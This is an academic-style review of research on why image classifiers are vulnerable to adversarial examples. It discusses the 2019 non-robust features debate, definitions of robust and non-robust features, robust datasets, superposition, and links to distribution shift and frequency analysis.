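A very simple rule solves this problem by averaging all the values and answering "white" if the result is above zero. Since noise never takes a white picture's values below 0.9, an attacker who can change each value by less than 0.9 can't fool the rule. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of their labels, including the wrong ones. After that, a change of 0.01, a little over one step on an ordinary 255-step brightness scale, was enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture.

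The wrong labels cause the vulnerability. About 1,000 training pictures are mislabelled, and a mislabelled white square differs from the other white squares only in its noise. To fit the wrong label, the network has to memorise that noise and respond to it strongly enough to outweigh the whiteness of the whole picture. Nakkiran noted that the pixel noise and the wrong labels are both essential. Without pixel noise, all white squares would be identical, and no network could give some of them a different label. If every label were correct, the network could fit them all using brightness alone.

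A rough calculation for a linear model shows why such a tiny change can be enough. Suppose the model scores brightness but also has extra weights, which are the sum of the 1,000 memorised noise patterns, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by 0.01 in the worst direction shifts the part of the score that comes from these extra weights about four times as much as a memorised picture does. The attacker's shift is larger because it exploits all 1,000 patterns at once, while a memorised picture matches only one of them well.

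Stopping training early avoids the problem, because the network learns about brightness first and memorises the exceptions later. Nakkiran found that a network stopped after one pass through the data was robust.

Both sides found support in this example. Nakkiran took it to show that a network can become vulnerable by overfitting even when the data have no vulnerable directions. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that standard networks do not become vulnerable on the squares without label noise or overfitting, so the architecture and the training method aren't enough to explain the result.

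The two readings are compatible because "the data" can mean either a particular training set or the patterns that help to classify new pictures. Wrong labels are data only in the first sense. Training matters too, since stopping after one pass removes the vulnerability without changing any pictures.

Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main explanation for CIFAR-10, however. Each picture in the robust dataset keeps the label of the photograph it replaces, so any mistakes in the CIFAR-10 labels remain. A network trained on this dataset still gets 48.20% of test photographs right under attack, compared with 4.49% for a network trained on the original photographs.

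### Testing the robust dataset with stronger attacks

The 48.20% comes from PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss. Where that gradient is almost zero, PGD has no direction to follow, even if an adversarial example is nearby. A network with such flat regions can look robust when it isn't. Ilyas and colleagues had run PGD for up to 2,500 steps and had also tried a different loss function, and accuracy never fell by more than two points, but both checks relied on gradients.

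Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, argued that flat gradients had made the earlier results misleading. They had been designing their own robust training data by adjusting the pictures until a classifier fitted to them would withstand an attack. To make this practical, they used kernel regression, in which a formula gives the fitted classifier directly from its training data. On handwritten digits, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.07% to 42.94%, while accuracy on unaltered digits fell by less than one percentage point.

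But their models did badly against attacks that don't depend on gradients, and Tsilivis and colleagues found that the models' gradients had nearly vanished. They reported the same problem in networks trained on the 2019 robust dataset, which also failed against these attacks when the perturbations were large enough.

Researchers now usually check for this with AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a set of four main attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks that they have converged. Two are versions of PGD, and a third searches for the nearest point where the network's answer changes. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches of the picture and needs no gradient.

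*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports that a network trained on a rebuilt version of the robust dataset had 18.93% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5. That is not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, accuracy was 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack, so PGD overestimated the robustness by only about two points.

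Part of the disagreement comes from whether the training images were randomly flipped and cropped. This is usual when training image classifiers, but Tsilivis and colleagues did not do it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* compares both ways of training on the same robust dataset. Adding flips and crops more than doubled accuracy under an L2 AutoAttack, from 8.24% to 19.49%.

The training objective may matter as well. The same paper describes networks that learned from robust pictures without labels, before a linear classifier learned to name the classes. One method was contrastive learning, in which a network learns to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same thing. The network trained this way kept only 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. However, this version of the robust dataset gave little protection even to a network trained with labels, which kept 3.52%.

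### Better robust data

The results so far might be weak only because the 2019 procedure was a poor way to build robust data. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, optimised the pictures directly. Their algorithm repeatedly trains a network on the current pictures, attacks it on ordinary photographs, and adjusts the pictures to lower the network's loss under attack. A network given standard training on the final pictures kept 59.52% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.25.

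Wu and colleagues compare this with 48.20% for the 2019 dataset. Ilyas and colleagues reported the same figure against PGD, so it may not come from AutoAttack, and the improvement may be larger than it looks. Flat gradients probably don't explain the 59.52% accuracy, because one of the attacks used to measure it doesn't rely on gradients. Data can evidently make standard training produce real robustness to small changes, though Wu and colleagues had to attack networks throughout their search for the right data.

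They also proved that, in a simple case, changing the training data is enough to make a classifier robust. The data resemble those in the simple model of Zhang and colleagues, with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak ones. A linear classifier trained on ordinary data can be more than 99% accurate and still fall below 0.2% under attack. The best training data keep the robust feature and replace every weak one with a constant. A classifier trained on these data learns nothing from the weak features, so its accuracy is at least p with or without an attack. If p is 0.97, it is about two points less accurate without an attack than the classifier trained on ordinary data.

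### Why fragile features come back

In a photograph, nobody can replace the fragile features with a constant and leave the rest alone. Crawford and colleagues think this is why the robust dataset falls short. They rebuilt it and tested networks with PGD under L-infinity budgets:

| Training | Unaltered photographs | Under attack, 3/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on ordinary photographs | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
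| Standard, on the robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, on ordinary photographs | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The 2.0% was measured with a budget of 8/255, far larger than either budget Ilyas and colleagues used, so it doesn't refute the 2019 result. Changing every value by 3/255 gives an L2 distance of about 0.65, and the robust dataset still gives considerable protection at that size. It gives almost none against larger changes that adversarial training can often resist.

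One possible explanation was that the robust dataset removes fragile features but leaves bugs specific to each network. Crawford and colleagues checked this with their score, which measures whether an attack also affects other copies of the network. At 8/255, only 6.4% of successful attacks scored below 0.05, the range that suggests a bug. Most attacks exploited patterns that the copies shared, so the network seemed to have learned fragile features again.

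To look at those features, they repeated the 2019 rebuilding procedure, this time matching the representation of the network trained on the robust dataset. If its features were robust, a truck rebuilt to match a frog should look like a frog. Instead, the pictures still looked like their starting images, much as in the control dataset. This is a judgement by eye from sample pictures, but it agrees with the attack results.

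Their explanation is that robust features contain smaller, fragile ones, as a bird's shape comes with feather texture. A network with standard training can rely on the texture, while adversarial training discourages this because its attacks keep disrupting the texture. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a network's features depend on how it processes the pictures as well as on the dataset. On this view, training determines which of the patterns available in the data a network uses.

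### Too many features in too little space

Another recent proposal concerns how a network stores its features. A layer with 500 numbers has room for 500 features if each one gets a direction at right angles to all the others. A network can represent more by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap usually does little harm because most features are absent from any one picture, so few interfere with each other at once.

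An attacker can create interference deliberately. For example, if 100 minor features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising one of them by 0.05 would hardly affect "cat", but raising all of them by 0.05 would increase it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. Such networks represent more features when each feature is rare, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often the features appeared. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where pairs of features shared a direction with opposite signs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

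Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real image classifier, so their evidence there is less direct. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features at a time. These worked better on adversarially trained ResNet-18s, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. In the last layer they examined, images altered by PGD, a multi-step attack, also activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features as unaltered images did. A simpler one-step attack raised the number by only about 2%.

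The autoencoder result fits the 2019 account equally well. If adversarial training makes a network discard fragile features, the network has fewer features to represent, so superposition falls. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that other causes may contribute in real networks and that they can't measure how much of the vulnerability superposition explains.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this information through only m numbers. They could recompute the right answer after any change to the input, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the right answer.

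When m equalled k, the network had room to keep the classes separate, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any budget. With less room, attacks did succeed, and Stevinson and colleagues could predict their direction:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

Here δ is the change to the input, W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions the network uses for the original and target classes. The predicted changes had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those that PGD found, where 1 is a perfect match.

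As with the squares, the network is vulnerable even though a simple, exact rule solves the task. Here a lack of room is enough to cause the vulnerability, without wrong labels or memorised noise. The data still matter because they affect how the network arranges its classes. When evidence for neighbouring classes tended to appear together, separately trained networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. When all the evidence was independent, the arrangements varied and only 5% transferred. So networks can share a weakness because the data led them to similar arrangements, even when there is no fragile pattern for them to learn.

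The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate them, and added a narrow layer just before the class scores. When this layer had two numbers to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of the classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation was only 0.16.

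These correlations describe the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed. They also concern only the final layer, where ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have far more than ten numbers to represent ten classes, so overlap between classes is probably a minor cause of their vulnerability. Overlap between features in earlier layers could matter more. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

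### Have better models become robust?

In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues predicted that fixing the bugs in models would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples. The results from 2025 and 2026 match that prediction so far. The ResNet-50 that Crawford and colleagues trained in the standard way still failed almost completely at 8/255, and removing most of the bugs with sharpness-aware minimisation gave no protection against the larger attacks.

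Weight decay, a common remedy for overfitting that keeps a network's weights small, could make the network more vulnerable. When Stevinson and colleagues increased it from 0.1 to 2.0 in a vision transformer without a narrow layer, the representation shrank from 29 effective dimensions to 6, and the correlation between class overlap and the form of attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This suggests that weight decay can increase interference between features, although it doesn't establish that more attacks succeed.

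These are all small image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about whether much larger models have the same weakness. The competing explanations also differ on whether size should help. If the main problem is a lack of room, a larger network should be more robust, as long as it doesn't fill the extra room with more features. But extra room wouldn't keep a network from using fragile patterns if the main problem is that those patterns are useful.

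Adversarial training makes a model more robust, but only up to a point. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Crawford and colleagues kept 61.6% accuracy under a perturbation budget of 8/255, but 14.2% at 16/255.

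## What exactly is a non-robust feature?

The claim that photographs contain useful non-robust features is unclear unless "non-robust feature" is clearly defined. Ilyas and colleagues defined the term formally, but two of the Distill comments found faults in their definition. Nakkiran argued that every dataset has non-robust features under this definition, and Goh showed that it also covers features that should count as bugs.

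### The 2019 definitions

The definitions cover two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful. With E for the average over the data and δ for a change within the perturbation budget, the definitions are:

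- A feature is ρ-useful if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, where ρ is above zero.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if E[ lowest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ] ≥ γ, where γ is above zero.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

The first average is the feature's usefulness. If the two classes are equally common, it is the correlation between the feature and the label, so it can't exceed 1. The second, the feature's robust usefulness, is the same average after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. It can fall far below −1, because an attack may push f to values it never takes on real images. A useful feature is non-robust if its robust usefulness is negative, meaning an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

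These formulas don't mention human perception. It comes in only through the budget, which researchers choose small enough that people won't notice the change.

### Why Nakkiran called the definition vacuous

Nakkiran refused to use this definition because, under it, "every distribution has 'non-robust features'". He added that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust feature with the same values on the data.

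We can use his black and white squares to show how to build such a partner. Let f be the average of the values in a square, which is about +1 for white and −1 for black. It matches the label for nine squares in ten, so its usefulness is about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An attack that can change each value by 0.01 can move f by only 0.01, which leaves a robust usefulness of about 0.79.

Now let g equal f, except that g = −f on images in which every value is an exact multiple of 0.001. The noise in the squares varies continuously, so the probability of drawing such an image is zero. f and g therefore agree on the data and are equally useful. But an attacker can turn any square into one of the exceptions by rounding each value to the nearest multiple, which changes it by at most 0.0005. Rounding a white square hardly affects f, but it moves g from about +1 to about −1. The robust usefulness of g is therefore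 about −1, so g is a useful non-robust feature.

Image files store brightness in whole steps, but almost the same trick works on them. Suppose g reverses f only when all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture are even numbers. Hardly any photograph meets this condition by chance, but an attacker can make any photograph do so by changing about half of its values by one step each. The altered picture is then at an L2 distance of about 0.15 from the original, well within the limit of 0.5.

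No network would learn g, so the natural way to exclude it is to count only functions that networks tend to learn as features. But non-robust features would then depend on the networks as well as the data, which gives up part of the original claim. Requiring f to be continuous isn't enough, because a continuous function can still change very steeply around each exceptional image. Nakkiran wanted an "intrinsic" definition, one that depends only on the geometry of the data distribution and not on the type of classifier or the particular training set.

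The trick works because a function's accuracy on the data doesn't limit what it does on other inputs. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the same point about whole classifiers, which can have adversarial examples even with the lowest possible error if the data don't fill the space of possible inputs.

### Goh's formula for linear features

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, wanted to know what a non-robust feature might look like. He studied the simplest kind, a weighted sum of pixel values:

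f(x) = a · x / s

Here a is the list of weights, and s is the standard deviation of a · x over the data. Goh first shifts the pixel values so that their average is zero. When an attacker adds δ to the image, the feature changes by a · δ / s, whatever the image shows. The most damaging δ within an L2 budget of ε points straight along the weights, in whichever direction hurts, and moves the feature by ε‖a‖/s, where ‖a‖ is the length of the list of weights. So

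robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε ‖a‖ / s

For an L-infinity budget, the sum of the absolute weights replaces ‖a‖. The last term is the ratio of how far an attacker can move the feature to how much it varies naturally. If a feature measures a single direction in which photographs vary with standard deviation σ, the term is ε/σ. An attacker can therefore easily overwhelm a feature that barely varies in real photographs.

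Goh split the CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs into their singular vectors, a standard set of patterns ordered from those in which the pictures vary most to those in which they vary least. He then plotted each pattern's usefulness against its robustness. The fine, high-frequency patterns were less robust than the others but also less useful. No single pattern stood out as both useful and non-robust.

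He could still construct such features by combining patterns, and he found two ways to do it.

Goh's first construction combined many weak features by summing all the patterns below some level of robustness, each with the sign that agreed with the label. Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated patterns, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.05 with the label. If their values follow bell curves, a classifier that uses one of them is right about 52% of the time. Summing them multiplies the useful part by 100 but the standard deviation by only 10, so usefulness rises to 0.5 and accuracy to about 72%. At a budget of 0.05, the last term in the formula is still 0.05/0.01 = 5, so robust usefulness is −4.5. Goh thought this construction came closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

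The second was to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose x₁ equals the label and x₂ is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Give them weights of 1 and 100:

- The sum is x₁ + 100x₂. Each part has a standard deviation of 1, so s = √2 ≈ 1.41.
- Usefulness is 1/1.41 ≈ 0.71.
- The length of the weights is √(1² + 100²) ≈ 100.
- Robust usefulness at a budget of 0.05 is 0.71 − 0.05 × 100/1.41 ≈ −2.8.

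The combination of x₁ and x₂ counts as a useful non-robust feature, but it is useful only because of x₁, which an attack of this size can hardly affect. It is fragile because of x₂, which predicts nothing. Goh regarded this "cross contamination" as a flaw in the definition.

This is the World 1 cartoon, in which a classifier combines sensible evidence with a large weight on an irrelevant coordinate. Under the 2019 definition, any accurate but vulnerable classifier is itself a useful non-robust feature. Suppose a classifier always answers +1 or −1 and is right on 95% of untouched images but on none under attack. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and its robust usefulness is −1. If such a classifier counts as a non-robust feature, then adversarial examples come from non-robust features by definition, whatever actually causes them.

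### Do the experiments exclude contaminated features?

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows contaminated features, but argued that the shifted-label experiment rules them out. An attack on such a feature would change only its useless part. The robust part would still indicate the original class, but the image would now have the wrong label, so a new model would learn the wrong rule and fail on real photographs.

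The two invented examples support this argument. With only two classes, shifting the labels means swapping them. When the attack targets the contaminated feature, it moves x₂ by 0.05 towards the new label and x₁ by only 0.0005. In the new training data, x₂ predicts the new label very well and x₁ predicts the opposite label. On untouched data, x₂ is noise again, so a model that learned to use x₂ does no better than chance, and a model that learned to use x₁ is always wrong.

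In the sum of 100 weak patterns, by contrast, each pattern naturally leans towards the true label by 0.0005, and the attack moves it towards the new label by 0.005. A new model therefore learns the right sign for every pattern. These signs also work on untouched data, so the model can again be right about 72% of the time.

The reply is right that contaminated features alone can't explain why a network trained on shifted labels correctly classified 43.7% of unmodified photographs. Goh called it surprising that the experiment could distinguish his two constructions when the definition couldn't.

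In a remark added to their paper, Ilyas and colleagues credited Goh and conceded that their definition may not match the intuitive idea of a non-robust feature. They also wrote that their results "precluded" contaminated features, which is too strong. The results show that PGD changed some features whose fragile part was useful, but they don't rule out that the attacked network also had contaminated features. Nakkiran's attack produced what Engstrom and colleagues predict for contamination, since a network trained on his shifted-label images got only 2.5% of real photographs right.

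In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues also pointed to a simple case from the paper in which the data alone determine the best classifier and how easily it is fooled. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, with the same shape but opposite centres. The best classifier weights each independent coordinate by its average in one class divided by its variance. Suppose one coordinate has class averages of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has averages of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is more predictive because its averages are two standard deviations from the midpoint, compared with one for the first. It gets a weight of 40, while the first gets a weight of 1. A typical example then scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and an L2 change of about 0.125 can reduce that score to zero.

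Ilyas and colleagues studied two classes that follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. They proved that, for a fixed total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction. Adversarial training makes the classifier act as if the narrow directions were wider, so it relies on them less. The non-robust feature in this setting is a property of the data, but classes of real images, such as trucks and frogs, don't follow matching Gaussian distributions.

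### Definitions based on the data alone

One way around Nakkiran's objection is to look for robust features instead. Anyone can make a robust feature non-robust, as g does, but some datasets may not have a robust feature at all. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) took this approach in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, before the Distill exchange. They link every pair of data points within a chosen distance of each other, then look for a function that varies across the dataset but differs little between linked points.

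Garg and colleagues' simplest example has two clusters. Points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, and points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart. If we link points up to 6ε apart, no link joins the clusters, and moving every point by ε can't change which cluster it belongs to. The function that identifies a point's cluster is therefore perfectly robust. They also proved that, under certain conditions, if their method finds no robust function, none exists. But the method doesn't use labels, so a robust feature in their sense may be useless for the task. The method also doesn't identify fragile patterns that predict the label.

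Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, tested whether the most accurate possible classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Finding that classifier requires knowing the exact distribution of the images, so they fitted statistical models to photographs of faces and handwritten digits and drew new, slightly blurry images from the models. This gave them 15 two-class datasets for which they could compute the best classifier.

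They proved that the best classifier is robust if the classes are well separated and vary in similar ways, and vulnerable if there are strong asymmetries. On male and female faces, fooling it took an average L2 change of 3.3 in a symmetric version of the data and 0.9 in an asymmetric one. They then trained ordinary convolutional networks on the symmetric versions, and all 15 were vulnerable. For telling smiling from unsmiling faces, these were the average changes needed:

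| Classifier | Average L2 change needed to fool it |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine with a flexible boundary | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

Training the convolutional networks on up to a million pictures brought no significant improvement. Richardson and Weiss concluded that adversarial examples are often an avoidable "bug". Their results are good evidence that networks can be vulnerable even when the task doesn't require it. However, data can contain useful fragile patterns even when the best classifier is robust. If x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.01y, a robust classifier can rely on x₁, but x₂ is still a useful non-robust feature. The networks may have been using patterns like x₂.

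*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) instead defines a feature as non-robust if some allowed change makes its distribution nearly the same in both classes. This can disagree with a definition based on averages. If a few extreme values create most of the difference between the class averages, an attack might make the distributions almost identical while the averages stay apart. The definition avoids Nakkiran's objection because it treats each input coordinate as a feature, which excludes functions like g, but it also means that a feature of a photograph is just one colour value of one pixel.

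### Definitions that include the learner

Other researchers have let the definition depend on how a model learns. Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal did so for a different purpose in *Distributional Generalization* (2020). They call a way of labelling images a "distinguishable feature" if a given training method can learn it from a given number of examples. Labelling CIFAR-10 pictures by whether they contain grass might be one. They argue that the definition must depend on the type of classifier, because a more powerful classifier can distinguish more features.

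Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used a theory of extremely wide networks. When such a network trains in very small steps, its architecture and training data determine its average final output through a formula. The formula uses a measure of similarity between images, Θ, and splits the output into a sum of features:

f_i(x) = (1/λ_i) · Θ(x, X) v_i · (v_i · Y)

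X and Y are the training images and their labels, and Θ(x, X) lists how similar x is to each training image. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the table of similarities between training images are v_i and λ_i. Tsilivis and Kempe scored each feature by its accuracy as a classifier, with and without an attack.

On cars and planes from CIFAR-10, many of the first 100 features were useful but non-robust, and these looked random to people. So a single component can be both useful and non-robust, unlike in Goh's plot. The features with the largest eigenvalues, which the network learns first, tended to be robust, but keeping only the robust features did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust. These tests don't rule out contamination, because a contaminated feature would also be accurate on untouched images and fail under attack.

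*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* sets a stricter standard for usefulness. It treats a feature as a filter that turns one image into another and trains networks on the filtered images in four ways, one with labels and three without, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. The score is the accuracy in the worst of the four cases, divided by the same method's accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the robust dataset scored 0.791 and the control dataset, which Ilyas and colleagues built from the features of a standard network, scored 0.307. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

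That conclusion concerns a different property from the one in dispute, because a pattern that predicts the label is still useful in the 2019 sense even if it doesn't help to fill in a picture. The comparison may also be unfair. Each control image mostly shows an unrelated picture, so a method that learns without labels gains little by keeping the faint pattern.

None of these definitions has replaced the one from 2019. Crawford and colleagues still use it, adding only that the features must correlate with the data distribution. That requirement doesn't exclude g or Goh's contaminated feature, because both correlate with the label. Mouton and colleagues refer readers to the 2019 paper for the formal definition. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) keeps the formulas but restricts features to the outputs of neurons just before a network's final layer.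 *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* does much the same and calls a feature "a property of a classifier".

Theorists often avoid the problem by building the distinction into artificial data. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) assigns each class one robust and one non-robust pattern "for the sake of mathematical simplicity". *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) follows that paper, making robust features strong and non-robust ones weak but more numerous, and calls this an approximation. *Natural Jammers* (October 2026) summed up the 2019 idea as patterns that are "highly predictive yet imperceptible to humans", although the formal definition has no condition about human perception.

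## Is this one case of a wider failure on unfamiliar data?

The 2019 definition of a non-robust feature covers only small, deliberate changes to an image. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks thought this view of the problem was too narrow. Image classifiers also make mistakes without an attacker, on pictures taken in fog, in poor light or with a faulty camera. These are examples of distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differ from its training data.

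Gilmer and Hendrycks argued in their comment that people who study distribution shift already had the explanation. Models rely on superficial correlations, which hold in the training data but can fail elsewhere. A classifier that recognises boats partly by the water around them will do worse on boats in a car park. On this view, the hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of that principle, and adversarial examples result from searching for the worst possible shift.

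The part about the worst shift is true almost by definition. Take the ordinary distribution of images, D, and consider every distribution Q that one can make by moving each image at most ε and keeping its label. Then

largest average loss over any such Q = average over D of the largest L(θ, x + δ, y)

The right-hand side is the quantity that adversarial training tries to minimise, but the equation doesn't explain why the loss is high. Nakkiran's bugs are also worst-case shifts, and they exploit no correlation in the data. The claim about superficial correlations therefore needs its own evidence.

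### Learning from pictures that look grey

Gilmer and Hendrycks took their main evidence from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), which Gilmer co-wrote. The paper treats an image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes. Wide stripes (low frequencies) make up the broad areas of light and colour, and narrow stripes (high frequencies) make up fine texture and sharp edges.

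Yin and colleagues removed all but the high frequencies from ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested a classifier on what was left. These pictures look plain grey to a person unless their values are rescaled. The classifier's top answer among 1,000 categories was still right for 50% of the test pictures. Another classifier, given only low frequencies, was right for over 30% of pictures that looked like blobs of colour.

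In one respect this is cleaner evidence than the experiment with mislabelled images. There is no attack through which robust features could leak in, and no earlier network to copy. The pictures contain information that people don't notice but a network can learn.

However, this classifier had nothing else to learn from, so its 50% accuracy doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on the same detail. The experiment also didn't test whether these features are non-robust in the 2019 sense. Goh's formula suggests they are, because they are so faint.

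Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result, and wrote that other families of useful but incomprehensible patterns would further support their thesis.

### Single waves and fog

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to the test images:

x_new = x + r · v · U

Here U is a single wave with norm 1, v sets its strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random. They measured the error rate for each wave and mapped the results, with the lowest frequencies in the centre. On CIFAR-10 they set v to 4, at least eight times the L2 budget of Ilyas and colleagues, so the changes are easy to see. The changes are not aimed at any particular image or network.

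The network with standard training made many mistakes on all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much more resistant to high-frequency waves but less resistant to the lowest ones. Training on images with random noise had a similar effect. Yin and colleagues concluded that both methods make a network rely more on low-frequency information, which should help against noise and blur but hurt in fog, since fog mostly changes the low frequencies.

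They checked this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 kinds of computer-generated damage, each at five levels of severity. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| All 15 kinds of damage | 77.3% | 81.0% |

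Gilmer and Hendrycks wrote that adversarial training lowered accuracy under fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports those numbers for the most severe loss of contrast. For the most severe fog, it reports a fall from 76.6% to 44.2%. The mistake doesn't weaken the argument, because the drop for fog is slightly larger than the one they cited.

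The adversarially trained network was already nine points worse than the standard network on unaltered images, which accounts for about half of the average gap between them under fog. The rest is there because fog hurt the adversarially trained network more, lowering its score by 14.7 points compared with 6.3 for the standard network.

Whether adversarial training harms robustness overall depends on how one averages the results. Mean accuracy across the 15 kinds of damage rose from 77.3% to 81.0%. But the benchmark's usual score divides a network's error on each kind of damage by the standard network's error and averages the ratios. By that measure, adversarial training increased error by 8%. The standard network makes few mistakes in fog, so the mistakes that adversarial training adds almost triple the error there, while the large gain on glass blur only halves an error that was already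 high.

Frequency doesn't explain everything about fog either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. AutoAugment, a training method that applies a varied mix of image transformations, worked better. It raised average accuracy on the damaged images to 86% and helped with nearly every kind of damage, including fog.

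Gilmer and Hendrycks wanted researchers to stop concentrating on tiny perturbations, which they considered largely irrelevant to real-world security, and to build harder and more varied tests. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small perturbations are only a fraction of the changes a model should withstand. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also calls for models that can cope with camera defects and changes in lighting and weather.

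### Should adversarial examples be surprising?

Gilmer and Hendrycks also held that adversarial examples are no mystery once one knows how badly networks handle random noise. The argument comes from Ford and colleagues, and it is easiest to see for a classifier with a flat boundary between two classes. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in an image, and suppose that the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong. The distance from the original image to the boundary is then

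d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1 and μ is 1%, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away from the original, because the noise adds up over 3,072 values. So a classifier that makes only one mistake in a hundred on heavily speckled images must have a mistake more than 20 times closer to the clean image, and an attack will find it.

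Ford and colleagues found that several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks came close to the prediction for flat boundaries, even though deep networks' boundaries aren't flat. Several published defences that had proved ineffective against attacks also failed to improve robustness to noise, so testing with noise is an easy way to check new defences.

The formula links two symptoms without explaining either. A network might make mistakes on noisy inputs because it uses fragile patterns that noise destroys, or because of quirks that predict nothing. Engstrom and colleagues similarly replied that sensitivity to noise can be a sign of useful non-robust features. They added that most researchers had instead seen it as a defect, such as a boundary that passes too close to the data, and had expected better models to remove it. If so, the older work on noise had not anticipated their claim.

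### Are adversarial perturbations mostly fine detail?

Yin and colleagues had already found that attacks don't work mainly by changing high frequencies. If they did, the grey pictures would contain the features that Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, and blurring an image or compressing it as a JPEG would be a good defence. PGD perturbations for Yin and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network contained more high-frequency content than natural images do, but they were spread over the whole frequency range. The network was weak at almost every frequency, so an attacker who can't change fine detail can change lower frequencies instead.

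Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset. Attacks on standard CIFAR-10 networks tended towards high frequencies, while attacks on ImageNet networks were concentrated in low and middle frequencies. This difference remained after they shrank the ImageNet images, so image size didn't explain it. They also found that adversarial training with low-frequency perturbations protects against low-frequency attacks, and took this to contradict Yin and colleagues. The two results are compatible, though, because Yin and colleagues used random fog-like noise, while Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues used worst-case perturbations.

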